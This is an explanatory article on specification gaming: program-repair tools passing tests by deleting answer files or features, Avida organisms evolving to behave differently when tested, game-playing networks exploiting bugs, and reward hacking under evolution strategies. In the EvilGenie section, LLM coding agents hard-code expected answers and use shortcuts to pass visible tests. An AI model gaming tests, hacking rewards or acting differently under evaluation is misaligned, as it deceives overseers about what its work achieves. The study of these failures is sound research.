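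In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, even though they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files when it ran, and without them the scoring code gave full marks to that candidate and its peers. The code was written as if the files would always exist and no candidate could alter them. This evaluator bug did more damage than the empty list, because selection cannot favor better candidates once every candidate has a perfect score.

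A third project limited how much processor time each candidate could use, to stop programs stuck in an endless loop. Some candidates instead slept forever, which uses no processor time, so they never reached the limit. The designers had assumed that a program that never finishes must be using the processor. A limit on elapsed time would have caught the sleeping programs. Neither account gives these programs' scores, so it is unclear whether they passed any tests or only avoided the limit.

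Weimer suggested checking whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass a given test. He also described side effects that no test had rewarded. Some candidate programs emailed developers so often that Amazon sent the team a warning about spam.

According to Lehman and colleagues, better tests or a ban on certain behaviours eventually led to proper repairs in all three cases. Weimer had a similar experience with nullhttpd, a small web server with a security hole in the code for receiving data from users. GenProg passed the five tests by removing the server's ability to receive that data. Adding a sixth test led to a good repair.

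### A wrong patch by hand

One of the assignments in Le Goues, Holtschulte and colleagues, in *The ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*, is to compute the median of three numbers. This invented attempt at it has a bug:

```
1  m = a
2  if a < b:  m = b
3  if m > c:  m = c
4  return m
```

The program takes the larger of a and b, then lowers the result to c if c is smaller. The answer is correct unless c is the smallest of the three. Suppose the suite has three tests, each with a correct answer of 2.

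| Input (a, b, c) | Original program | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 1 (fails) | 2 |

The patch replaces "m = c" in line 3 with a copy of "m = a" from line 1. All three tests now pass, and the fitness rises from 2 to the maximum of 4. But the program is still wrong, since it returns 1 for the input 1, 3, 2.

The patched program is worse than the original. Of the six ways to order the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the original gets four right and the patched program gets only three.

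Fault localisation makes the search likely to find this patch early. Only the failing test runs "m = c", so that statement has a weight of 1, while the other five (counting each "if" as a statement) have 0.1 each. A mutation therefore picks it two times in three. The mutation must also choose replacement and the right donor, so the chance of producing this patch is about 1 in 25. A first population of 40 would contain it roughly four times out of five.

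Adding the input 1, 3, 2 as a fourth test stops the search from returning this wrong patch but doesn't help it find a correct one. No single edit of the kind GenProg makes can pass all four tests, because no statement in the program computes the smaller of a and b.

### What the 55 repairs contained

A patch that passes every test is often called plausible, whether or not it is correct. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) downloaded GenProg's published patches, applied them and compared the patched programs' outputs with the correct ones.

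| GenProg's patches | Number of patches | Bugs with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Published as repairs | 414 | 55 |
| Plausible | 110 | 18 |
| Correct | 5 | 2 |

So most of the patches had not even passed the tests. The evaluator had accepted them by mistake, for different reasons in the two programs that accounted for most of the repairs.

For libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, not the image it produced. These scripts, which libtiff's own developers seem to have written, let through 137 wrong patches out of 155.

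The script that ran PHP's tests was written in PHP, and GenProg ran it with the patched copy of PHP, so a candidate patch could break the program used to test it. When a script ends, the operating system returns a number that records both crashes and ordinary failures. GenProg's code threw away the lower eight bits, where a crash shows up, so it could count a crash as a pass. Weimer had described this kind of bug in his talk two years earlier, using the example of a patch that made PHP crash every time.

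Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting code or adding a single "return" or "exit" that skipped it. Often only one test used a faulty feature, so removing the feature got rid of the failure. One patch left the compression program gzip unable to decompress any non-empty file. Another removed a faulty safety check from libtiff, bringing back an old security hole that let attackers run their own code.

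Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, to see how much evolution contributed to GenProg's results. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct patches for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg. Deleting code is sometimes the right fix, as it was in Python's date code.

They then repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and reran GenProg on the cases where it had failed. It produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all incorrect, and none once they added tests for those too. This is less encouraging than the result for nullhttpd, where one more test was enough. One possible reason is that the search space lacked correct patches. Another tool's richer set of edits included correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg's search space contained only three of those patches. Another possible reason is the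 lack of partial credit.

Qi and colleagues were not neutral, because two of them, Long and Martin Rinard, were developing rival tools. But they published a test case for each plausible patch they called incorrect, so anyone could check their verdicts. They also found that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to what a program did. The collection method could not separate bug fixes from new features, since both make new tests pass.

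GenProg's *Evolutionary Program Repair* page still gives the original result of 55 out of 105. In a letter to *Communications of the ACM* about a December 2019 article, Rinard complained that GenProg's websites had not corrected this figure five years after he and his colleagues told GenProg's developers about the error.

### Measuring overfitting

A patch overfits when it passes the tests that guided the search but fails others that check the same requirements. Smith, Barr, Le Goues and Brun measured this in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), using 998 faulty programs from an introductory programming course.

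Each of the six assignments had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's description, and the researchers produced the other, mostly with a tool that generates tests to cover every branch of a model solution. They gave a repair tool one suite and used the other to judge its patches.

GenProg and RSRepair, also called TrpAutoRepair, both overfitted to the tests used to guide the repair, and their patches often broke behaviour that those tests barely covered. If a program already passed most of its tests, a patch was about as likely to break a held-out test as to fix one. Test suites that covered more of the program led to better patches, as did using the instructor's tests instead of the generated ones. Removing unnecessary edits from a patch made no difference to its quality.

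The students overfitted too. They could see how many of the instructor's tests their program passed but not the tests themselves, and the tools did no worse than the students. This is some evidence against the idea that overfitting is peculiar to evolution, although the programs were only about 20 lines long and the students were beginners.

Automatically generated tests can catch some overfitted patches, but not all. Opad, a tool presented in Yang (2017), runs patched programs on new inputs and looks for crashes and memory errors. It rejected 321 of 427 overfitted patches from GenProg and several similar tools. Opad does not need the correct output for each input, because a crash is wrong whatever the program is for. Rejecting the sorting program that returns an empty list would require a test that specifies the correct output.

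### The case for imperfect patches

In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), GenProg's creators accept that tests only partly describe what a program should do, and that some wrong program will always satisfy a partial description. They relied on tests because most real software has no better description of what it should do. They think GenProg mattered mainly because it showed that a search could produce useful patches for real programs at all.

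They also think comparing every patch with the developers' own fix is too strict. GenProg once stopped an attack on the directory server OpenLDAP by removing a faulty loop that handled large request tags. Unlike the developers' version, the patched server could accept only tags up to 127. But OpenLDAP defines only 30 tags, so in practice the two versions behave identically.

A patch that disables a rarely used feature may still be worth installing if an attack comes at night and nobody is on duty. In one GenProg experiment, a web server paused when it detected an attack and automatically installed GenProg's patch. The patch closed a security hole in PHP but also disabled replacing single characters in text. When the researchers replayed 12,000 past PHP requests, the share of responses that changed by even one byte was not statistically different from zero.

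A wrong patch can still show a human reviewer where the problem is. Qi and colleagues agree, and say that Kali's deletions often pinpoint the lines that need to change. The 2025 paper cites a study in which correct suggestions raised programmers' chances of fixing a bug much more than overfitted ones lowered them.

These are good arguments for using such tools with care, but they do not justify the figure of 55. The difference in OpenLDAP's unused tags is harmless, but a gzip that cannot decompress files is useless. Le Goues and colleagues also do not discuss the faulty test scripts, which account for nearly three-quarters of the published patches. A patch that removes a feature is valid only if someone has decided that they can do without the feature, and passing a test suite that never uses the feature does not show that anyone has.

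### Programs written by language models

Language models now write many patches, and researchers still usually judge them by running tests. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) examined whether programs that pass their tests are also correct. The agents wrote new programs to solve difficult programming contest problems, instead of repairing old ones. Each agent could read and edit the test files, but the researchers held back 30 per cent of the tests, up to ten.

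On the 145 problems with sound tests, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, wrote 114 programs that passed all the visible tests, and 112 of these were legitimate solutions that also passed the hidden tests. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, wrote 70 programs that passed the visible tests, of which 61 were legitimate. Both agents had a far higher share of legitimate solutions than GenProg, which had 5 correct patches out of 110, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

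Two of Claude Code's other nine programs were honest attempts that failed a hidden test, and one had some of the expected answers written into it. The remaining six used shortcuts that worked on many inputs but did not solve the general problem, such as always returning 0 for large inputs when 0 is usually right. Three of these six also passed the hidden tests. Hidden tests drawn from the same source as the visible ones tend to have the same gaps. Smith and colleagues had avoided this problem by using two suites with different origins.

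Another nine problems had faulty tests, which rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. A program without hard-coded answers had little chance of passing some of these tests, and the agents hard-coded expected answers much more often on these nine problems. Codex did so on four, Claude Code on three and Google's Gemini CLI on two.

Reading the code was a better way to detect cheating than running more tests. Gabor and colleagues had GPT-5 judge the submissions from Codex and Claude Code. On the problems with sound tests, it caught every known case and raised one false alarm, although there were only 12 known cases in all. They also compared a wider range of models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found no clear overall trend in cheating over time. Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less as they became more capable, but the newer models could solve more of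 the problems honestly, so they may now cheat on harder tasks instead.

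## Digital organisms that behaved differently when tested

Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, worked with digital organisms that copied themselves. He tested each mutant separately so that he could delete any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop copying themselves during the test, but outside it they copied themselves faster than before. This was a harder problem than GenProg's faulty patches, which behaved the same way in the tests as everywhere else and which better tests exposed.

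### Programs that compete for memory and processor time

*Models of Extinction* describes artificial life as a class of simulations that imitate natural selection without an external fitness function. An early example is Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray developed in 1990. Its programs share a block of memory called the soup. According to the *documentation for the Tierra Simulator* (1998), each program has at least one processor of its own, which the computer simulates by running each program briefly in turn.

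A run starts with one ancestor program that can copy itself. The copying is deliberately unreliable, so mutants appear, and the system makes room by killing the oldest programs or those that cause the most errors. Programs that copy themselves quickly and accurately leave more descendants, so nobody has to score them.

Lehman and colleagues recount that Ray expected to tinker for years before anything interesting happened, but complex ecologies appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing. Some of the new programs were parasites. A Tierra program locates parts of its own code by searching for short patterns, and the search can also find a match in another program. The parasites had lost their copying code and reproduced by running a neighbour's. Their shorter genomes were faster to copy. Other programs then evolved patterns that the parasites could not match, and "hyper-parasites"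 captured the parasites' processors and used them to copy themselves.

The parasites were a surprising but legitimate result, since Ray wanted to see what would evolve. They exploited other programs in a system that had no score to game.

### How an Avida organism copies itself

Avida is a similar system, which Ofria helped to develop. The science writer Carl Zimmer (2005), in *Aliens Invade East Lansing*, noted that it can run through a hundred thousand generations in a matter of hours. Experiments usually start from a hand-written ancestor of about 50 instructions that can copy itself and do nothing else. The instructions that matter most, which TeachEngineering's *Survival of the Fittest* lists for teachers, work as follows:

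1. One instruction reserves memory for an offspring.
2. A copy instruction copies a single instruction from parent to offspring and moves on to the next.
3. An "if" instruction checks whether the organism has just copied the end of its genome. If not, the program loops back to step 2.
4. A divide instruction splits off the offspring, which starts running as a separate organism.

Mutations can also change the loop that copies the genome. In one experiment, some organisms evolved genomes about twice the usual length. A mutation had put a second copy instruction into the loop, so the loop checked for the end of the genome only after copying two instructions. In a genome of 51 instructions, the 26th pass copies the last instruction and then the first one again, so the check misses the end. The loop continues until it has copied all 51 instructions a second time. The total is then 102, an even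 number, so the check detects the end.

Avida also gives organisms numbers to read, and it runs an organism's program faster if the organism outputs the result of a rewarded logical operation on them. Suppose an organism needs 400 steps to copy itself, and a mutation adds 10 steps that perform a task that doubles its speed. The organism now needs 410 steps but finishes them in the time that 205 used to take. Avida still has no target genome or explicit fitness function, but the researchers choose which tasks to reward, so their preferences have some influence on selection.

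Richard Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used these rewards to study a task called "equals", which compares two numbers bit by bit. According to *Discover* (2005), organisms evolved the ability to perform it in 23 of 50 runs of 16,000 generations each, but never when the researchers removed the rewards for simpler tasks. Partial credit was as necessary here as it is for bit strings. In two cases, though, a mutation on the way to "equals" halved the organism's fitness before a later mutation made the task possible. The simple algorithm with one parent and one child would have rejected that first mutation.

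The evolved versions used between 17 and 43 instructions. The shortest version Ofria could write by hand used 19, though the two counts may not measure exactly the same thing.

### A test that organisms could recognise

Ofria was studying how organisms evolve when mutations are frequent. Performing tasks helps them because it lets them copy themselves faster. Robustness also helps, because a random change to a robust program does little harm. To study robustness separately, Ofria tried to stop replication rates from improving. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment. It deleted mutants that were faster than their parents and kept the rest.

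Replication rates stayed level at first and then, to Ofria's surprise, began to rise. He eventually found that the test environment gave every organism the same input numbers. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers. The system deleted only mutants that replicated too fast, so a mutant that made no copies during the test passed it.

Organisms already read numbers to perform tasks, and a mutation can make their next step depend on which numbers they read. An organism can therefore behave differently when tested without having any model of Ofria or of testing. In an invented example, performing a new task raises an organism's replication rate from 1 to 2.

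| Mutant | Rate in the test | Rate in the population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not perform the task | 1 | 1 | Stays, with no advantage |
| Always performs the task | 2 | None | Deleted |
| Skips the task if it reads the test's numbers | 1 | 2 | Stays and spreads |
| Performs the task, but stops copying if it reads the test's numbers | 0 | 2 | Stays and spreads |

The last two kinds are probably much rarer than the second, because they need both the task and a suitable condition. But the test deletes every mutant of the second kind, while a single mutant of the third or fourth kind can start a growing line of descendants that inherit its behaviour. The task and the condition need not evolve at the same time. If the test's numbers seldom appear in the ordinary environment, a mutation that stops copying in response to them does almost no harm there, so it can persist by chance until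 the task evolves. That could explain why replication rates took a while to rise.

Lehman and colleagues class this case as a misspecified fitness function. It seems closer to an evaluator bug, because the rule against faster mutants matched what Ofria wanted, but the fixed test inputs allowed some faster mutants to pass.

### Organisms that performed tasks half the time

Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs, drawn from the same distribution as those in the ordinary environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose. The organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. The random inputs would have made this easy, since an organism that performs a task only when the first number is odd, for example, will do so about half the time.

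Suppose an ordinary organism makes one copy of itself per round, and an organism that performs the task makes two. A mutant that performs the task half the time has a 1/2 chance of getting through the test. If it does, it makes an average of 1.5 copies per round, so its line grows by a factor of 2.5 per round, compared with 2 for an ordinary line. After n rounds, the expected sizes of the two lines are

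½ × 2.5^n for the mutant and 2^n for the ordinary organism.

The mutant's line is slightly behind after three rounds, at 7.8 against 8, but ahead after four, at 19.5 against 16. A mutant that always performed the task would triple its line every round, but it would never pass the test.

This calculation includes only one test, whereas Ofria's system tested an organism after every new mutation. If a share u of all copies carry a new mutation, and at worst each of them faces the same gamble, the mutant's line gains

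1.5 × (1 − u/2)

surviving copies per organism per round, compared with 1 for an ordinary line. The gamble therefore pays as long as fewer than two-thirds of copies carry a new mutation. If exactly half do, performing the task half the time is the best possible choice. It yields 1.125 copies, while performing the task 40 or 60 per cent of the time yields 1.12.

The fix that finally worked was to track replication rates along each lineage and remove, in real time, any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors. An organism could keep its measured rate low only by actually copying itself slowly, which would give it no advantage. Comparing each organism with all its ancestors would also stop a lineage from speeding up through many steps that were each too small to detect.

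### Where the story comes from

Lehman and colleagues, including Ofria, published this account in 2018. In their 2026 sequel, Dharna and colleagues instead credit the discovery to a 2001 paper by Wilke, Wang and colleagues, who also included Ofria. That paper, *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest*, reports a different experiment.

Wilke and colleagues evolved 40 pairs of populations. Both members of a pair had the same ancestor and environment, but one had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the dominant organism from the low-mutation population replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When the researchers made the two compete at a range of mutation rates, the slower organism won in all 12 pairs once the rate was high enough, because it was more robust to mutations.

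In one pair, for example, organism A replicated 1.96 times as fast as organism B. If 80 per cent of mutations were fatal to A but only 20 per cent to B (invented percentages), then with an average of m mutations per copy, A would produce 1.96 × e^(−0.8m) viable copies for every e^(−0.2m) from B. A would outcompete B at m = 1, where the figures are 0.88 and 0.82, but lose to B at m = 1.5, where they are 0.59 and 0.74.

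Replication rates could rise in this experiment, whereas Ofria was trying to keep them constant. Neither the paper's summary nor its opening page mentions organisms that recognised a test. Lehman and colleagues cite the paper for the line of research Ofria was pursuing, and Dharna and colleagues probably took that citation as the source of the story.

Ofria had already told the story to *Discover* in 2005. In that version, the organisms stopped processing numbers when they recognised the test, rather than ceasing to copy themselves. Either behaviour would have passed the test, as the last two rows of the table show. The magazine doesn't mention the random inputs or the final fix, and it quotes Ofria as saying "I can't get them to stop adapting," so he may have solved the problem only later.

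Ofria ran the experiment himself, so there is little reason to doubt the main events. But neither version gives the organisms' code, the number of runs or the size of the increase in replication rates, so readers can't tell how easily this behaviour evolves.

### Whether to call it deception

*Discover* reports that the organisms had "tricked" Ofria, and Dharna and colleagues refer to their "understanding of the test". One way to defend such language is to define deception by what a system does, without requiring any intention. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, offers a definition of this kind, though not of deception itself. "Defeat device" is the legal term for mechanisms like Volkswagen's software that detected emissions tests and made the engine run more cleanly during them. Ferrara's definition has three conditions:

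- Some feature of the input distinguishes the test from ordinary use.
- The system's behaviour changes with that feature, and nobody has declared that it does.
- The system does better on the test's stated criterion than it does in ordinary use.

An engineer can install such a mechanism, or it can emerge without anyone designing it. Ofria's first organisms meet all three conditions, if appearing slow counts as doing well. The later organisms fail the first condition because their test inputs came from the same distribution as their ordinary inputs. They behaved the same way in both settings, and those that survived did so by chance.

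The argument against calling this deception is that deceiving someone normally means trying to make them believe something false, and an Avida organism is a short list of instructions with no beliefs about Ofria or anyone else. Lehman and colleagues, who compare the behaviour to playing dead in front of a predator, also point out that evolution has no foresight or intentions. The test deleted the organisms that performed too well, and the descendants of the others took over the population, so no organism changed its own behaviour to avoid deletion. The same caution applies to the signalling robots that led others away from food.

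The word used for this behaviour affects what people expect to happen next. "Deception" suggests that the organisms understood they were being tested, in which case they could look for other clues as soon as the test changed. Ofria's organisms only responded to particular numbers, so they would lose their protection when those numbers changed, until new mutations happened to help. "Defeat device" implies wrongdoing. Ferrara considers that an advantage when developers have obligations to meet, but it makes little sense for digital organisms. "Test-dependent behaviour" is a plainer and more accurate term.

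Dharna and colleagues compare the organisms with Claude 3 Opus, a language model that Anthropic tested in 2024 by hiding a sentence about pizza toppings among unrelated documents. The model found the sentence and answered the question, but added that someone might have inserted the sentence as a joke or to test whether it was paying attention. Ofria's organisms, by contrast, changed their behaviour without any commentary. Dharna and colleagues conclude that a system can get around a test without producing any reasoning that people could read. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites recent evidence that what language models learn about evaluations in training may also make them behave more safely, even when they never mention being evaluated.

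## Evolution strategies in two video games

Evolution can produce programs, and it can also train neural networks. A network's behaviour depends on numbers called weights, and an evolution strategy searches for weights that score well. In 2018, two research groups reported that game players trained this way had found unplanned solutions. One collected nearly a million points through an unknown bug in the arcade game Q*bert. The other stopped monsters from shooting in a simulation of Doom, but the trick did not work in the real game. Researchers have since used evolution strategies on language models, and some think the resulting models exploit rewards less than models trained with the usual method.

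### How the method trains a network

An evolution strategy makes many copies of a network and adds random noise to the weights of each. The noise is Gaussian, so small changes are common and large ones rare. Each copy plays the game, and the algorithm then moves the original weights towards those of the copies that did well.

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, let every copy influence the move in proportion to its score:

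θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ F_i ε_i.

Here θ is the list of weights, n is the number of copies, ε_i is the noise for copy i, F_i is its score, σ sets the size of the noise and α sets the size of the move. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used a simpler "canonical" rule from the 1970s, which ignores all but the best μ copies:

θ ← θ + σ · Σ w_i ε_i.

The copies are now sorted by score, best first, and the weight w_i is proportional to log(μ + 0.5) − log(i), so the best copy counts most. The weights add up to 1.

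Suppose a network has a single weight of 2.0, σ is 0.1, and the algorithm tests three copies.

| Noise | Weight tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2.10 | 300 |
| +0.5 | 2.05 | 200 |
| −1 | 1.90 | 100 |

For the first rule, it helps to subtract the average score of 200, which leaves 100, 0 and −100. The sum is 100 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 + (−100) × (−1) = 200. Dividing by nσ = 0.3 gives 667, and with α = 0.0001 the weight moves to 2.067. Half of this move comes from the worst copy, because the rule moves the weight away from copies that score below average. With μ = 2, the canonical rule gives the top two copies weights of 0.80 and 0.20. The move is 0.1 × (0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.5) = 0.09, so the new weight is 2.09.

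If the best copy had scored a million instead of 300, the canonical rule would have moved the weight by the same amount, because it uses only the order of the scores. The first rule would have moved it to about 280. Salimans and colleagues avoid this by replacing the scores with their ranks before applying the rule, so the size of the top score makes no difference there either.

The method is easy to spread over many computers. If they share the seeds of their random number generators, each can reconstruct the noise used by the others, so they need to exchange only scores. With 1,440 parallel workers, Salimans and colleagues took ten minutes to train a simulated humanoid to walk.

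CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) also learns what shape the noise should have. If changes to two weights tend to help only when made together, it starts making them together. This requires one number for every pair of weights and one for each weight alone. A network with 1,088 weights needs about 590,000 numbers, which is manageable, but one with 1.7 million weights would need more than a trillion.

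### A million points in Q*bert

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colours, while enemies give chase. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained networks with about 1.7 million weights to play it and seven other Atari games from screen pixels. In every generation, the algorithm tested 798 noisy copies of the current network and averaged the best 50. Each of the three runs per game used 400 processors for ten hours.

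Two choices in the set-up favoured unusual strategies. A test continued after the player lost a life, so a network could learn to sacrifice one. The researchers also counted points at their full value, whereas some reinforcement learning work limits large rewards. (Reinforcement learning is the more common way to train such players. It adjusts the network to make actions that led to high rewards more likely.)

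In one solution, the player stopped trying to finish the first level. It waited for an enemy to come close and jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed and died. The player earned points for the kill and repeated the cycle. Accounts differ on why this did not end the game. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that the player lost a life but gained enough points from the kill to earn another. Lehman and colleagues, whose co-authors include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, wrote a month later that a known bug kept the game from counting the jump as a lost life. The later version may be a correction. If the earlier one is right, the solution relied on a rule that awards extra lives for points, not on a bug.

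The other solution did use a bug, which nobody seems to have known about. If the player completed the first level in a particular sequence, the game did not move on to the second. The platforms blinked, and the player gained points rapidly while hopping, apparently at random, until the test reached its limit of 100,000 frames. This raised the best score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The on-screen counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over many times. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, were also unaware of the bug.

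The trick was unreliable. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested the network 30 times, each time with a random delay of up to 30 steps before it could act, and it got a low score 22 times. Its average score was still 263,242, compared with 16,673 and 5,137 for the final networks from the other two runs.

### Exploit or good play?

The researchers wanted a high score and got one through the game's own scoring. The fault was in the game, not in the code they had written to test the networks. The result is therefore valid, though surprising, for someone who wants to know the highest score Q*bert allows. Chrabaszcz and colleagues present it as a strength of evolution strategies, which in some games found ways to score that reinforcement learning had missed.

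Researchers use Atari games as benchmarks because a high score normally requires skills such as avoiding enemies and completing levels. A network that never reaches the second level has shown few of these skills. If researchers compare two algorithms by their average score on Q*bert, the result could depend mostly on which one happened to find the bug. It seems fair to call the solution both good play of the game and an exploit of the benchmark.

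In Alien, the best network did not rely on a bug. It picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to where enemies appear to collect points for killing them. It did not detect when the invincibility ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues note that large rewards sometimes drew players away from a game's main objective.

Most of the search's failures were more ordinary. In Seaquest, a submarine game, most runs settled on diving to the bottom and shooting left and right until the oxygen ran out. This strategy scored far more than random play, and the search rarely improved on it.

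### A learned model of Doom

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) evolved a player inside a simulator that was a neural network, unlike the hand-programmed physics that Sims's creatures exploited. The task was a Doom scenario called Take Cover, in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved if the player averages more than 750 over 100 games.

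The experiment had five stages:

1. A player that acted at random recorded 10,000 games.
2. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers.
3. A second network, the world model, learned to predict the next 64 numbers from the current ones and the player's action. It also predicted whether the player would die.
4. CMA-ES evolved a small controller of 1,088 weights entirely inside the world model, with survival time as the fitness.
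5. The researchers moved the controller to the real game.

In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing any fireballs in some of the simulated games. When a fireball did start to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving a certain way, though neither effect is possible in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber write that the model was exploitable partly because it was only an approximation learned from random play. It could not keep track of the number of monsters, for example. A controller under selection visits situations that a random player rarely reaches. The model has little data on these situations, so its predictions there are often wrong. If an error lengthens survival, selection favours controllers that return to it.

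Second, the controller received the world model's hidden state, the internal numbers the model uses to make its predictions. This helped the controller anticipate fireballs, but it was like giving a player access to the game engine's memory. The search could find actions that put the model into states where no fireball appeared.

The fitness function was reasonable, since surviving longer is also the aim of the real game. The fault was in the evaluator, whose errors came from what the model had failed to learn rather than from a mistake in the code.

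### Making the model less predictable

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to add randomness. Their world model assigns probabilities to several possible futures and draws one of them. A setting called temperature, τ, controls how random the draw is. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives a monster a 5 per cent chance of firing at the next step. The chance stays at 5 per cent at τ = 1, rises to about 7 per cent at τ = 1.15, and falls to roughly one in six trillion at τ = 0.1. In the experiment, monsters never fired at τ = 0.1, whatever the controller did.

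The researchers evolved controllers at five temperatures and tested them over 100 real games. The ± figures measure how much scores varied between games.

| Temperature | Score in the world model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

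In the real game, the controllers from the two lowest temperature settings scored slightly below the 210 averaged by a player acting at random, despite nearly perfect scores in the model. The controller evolved at a temperature of 1.15 comfortably beat the previous best score on a public leaderboard, 820, even though it scored less than half as much in the model as the low-temperature controllers.

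Randomness probably helps because an exploit works only if the model responds the same way each time. Extra noise disrupts a precise sequence of movements, but ordinary dodging still works. Engineers rely on a similar effect when they vary friction and mass in a robot simulator. Too much noise makes the model so hard that the controller learns less, as the drop at 1.30 suggests, although the controller trained at that setting was also more consistent. Each row seems to describe only one controller, so some of the difference between neighbouring rows may be luck.

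The remedy also requires access to the real game. The researchers could not have chosen the temperature from scores in the world model, because those scores were highest at the temperatures that produced the worst controllers. For harder tasks, they proposed letting the evolved controller play the real game, retraining the model on the results, and repeating the process. This would add data from the situations the controller steers toward.

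### From a thousand weights to billions

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that evolution strategies can train large language models directly, with only 30 noisy copies of the model per step. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more on far smaller networks. For years, most researchers had assumed that direct training would not work, because random changes to billions of weights seemed very unlikely to help.

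Their main comparison was with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning. GRPO has a model write several answers to the same prompt, then makes the words in the better answers more likely. GRPO's randomness comes from how each word is chosen, whereas an evolution strategy randomizes the weights of each copy, which then always writes the word it gives the highest probability. Randomizing the weights can be an advantage for long answers that receive a single score at the end, because Salimans and colleagues had shown that the noise in reinforcement learning's estimate grows with the number of actions, unlike the noise in an evolution strategy's.

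On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by arithmetic, the evolution strategy raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights from 31.2 to 66.8 per cent. The best reinforcement learning method reached 57.5 per cent. Some of the gaps depended on which implementation of reinforcement learning was used for comparison. For the smallest Qwen model, Qiu and colleagues first reported 14.4 per cent for the evolution strategy and 0.3 per cent for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. They then added other implementations of reinforcement learning, one of which reached 13.5 per cent.

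Later work has reduced the computation the method needs. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced EGGROLL, which builds the noise for a table of weights by multiplying two thin tables. For 4,096 × 4,096 weights, this can require as few as 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) use a simplified model to calculate that the approximation adds less than 0.1 per cent to the sampling noise at this size. They also halved the number of tests per noise direction and tested the modified method on models of up to 14 billion weights. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) applies evolution strategies to language models that act over many steps, and can improve the prompt at the same time as the weights.

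### Do evolution strategies exploit rewards less?

Qiu and colleagues claim that they do, on the basis of an experiment with a deliberately incomplete reward. They trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen model to give short answers and scored only the length:

R = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|.

For "Name one primary color", the reference answer is "Red", so any three-character answer gets a perfect score. A common safeguard in reinforcement learning is a penalty for KL divergence, which measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of the original model. The researchers ran GRPO with four penalty sizes and the evolution strategy with no penalty, repeating each setting four times. The rewards below are rescaled.

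| Method | KL penalty | Reward | KL divergence | Runs that exploited the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | Some |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | Some |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | None |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | None |
| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.001 | None | 0.889 | 0.274 | None |
| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.0015 | None | 0.919 | 0.813 | None |

The exploiting models produced short strings of nonsense symbols. Qiu and colleagues left these models out of the averages, so the first two rows cover only the runs without the exploit. A larger penalty stopped the exploit in GRPO, but the right size probably varies by task.

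This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the table covers only eight runs of the evolution strategy on one task. If each run had a one in four chance of ending in nonsense, all eight would still be clean 10 per cent of the time. A summary on the forum LessWrong, *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies*, also notes "a couple of examples" of the problem under the evolution strategy. These may be individual bad answers from a model that mostly behaved well.

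Qiu and colleagues suggest two main reasons for the difference. The first is that reinforcement learning tries random words at every position, so it has many chances to find a symbol that raises the reward. The second is that an evolution strategy in effect optimises the average score of all the networks near the current one, so an exploit that works only for very precise weights gains little. For example, if an exploit scores 100 but only one noisy copy in 20 can still perform it, the average is 5, assuming the others score nothing. An intended solution that scores 60 and survives in nine copies out of ten averages 54. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for their broader explanation that noise in the weights smooths out a jagged reward.

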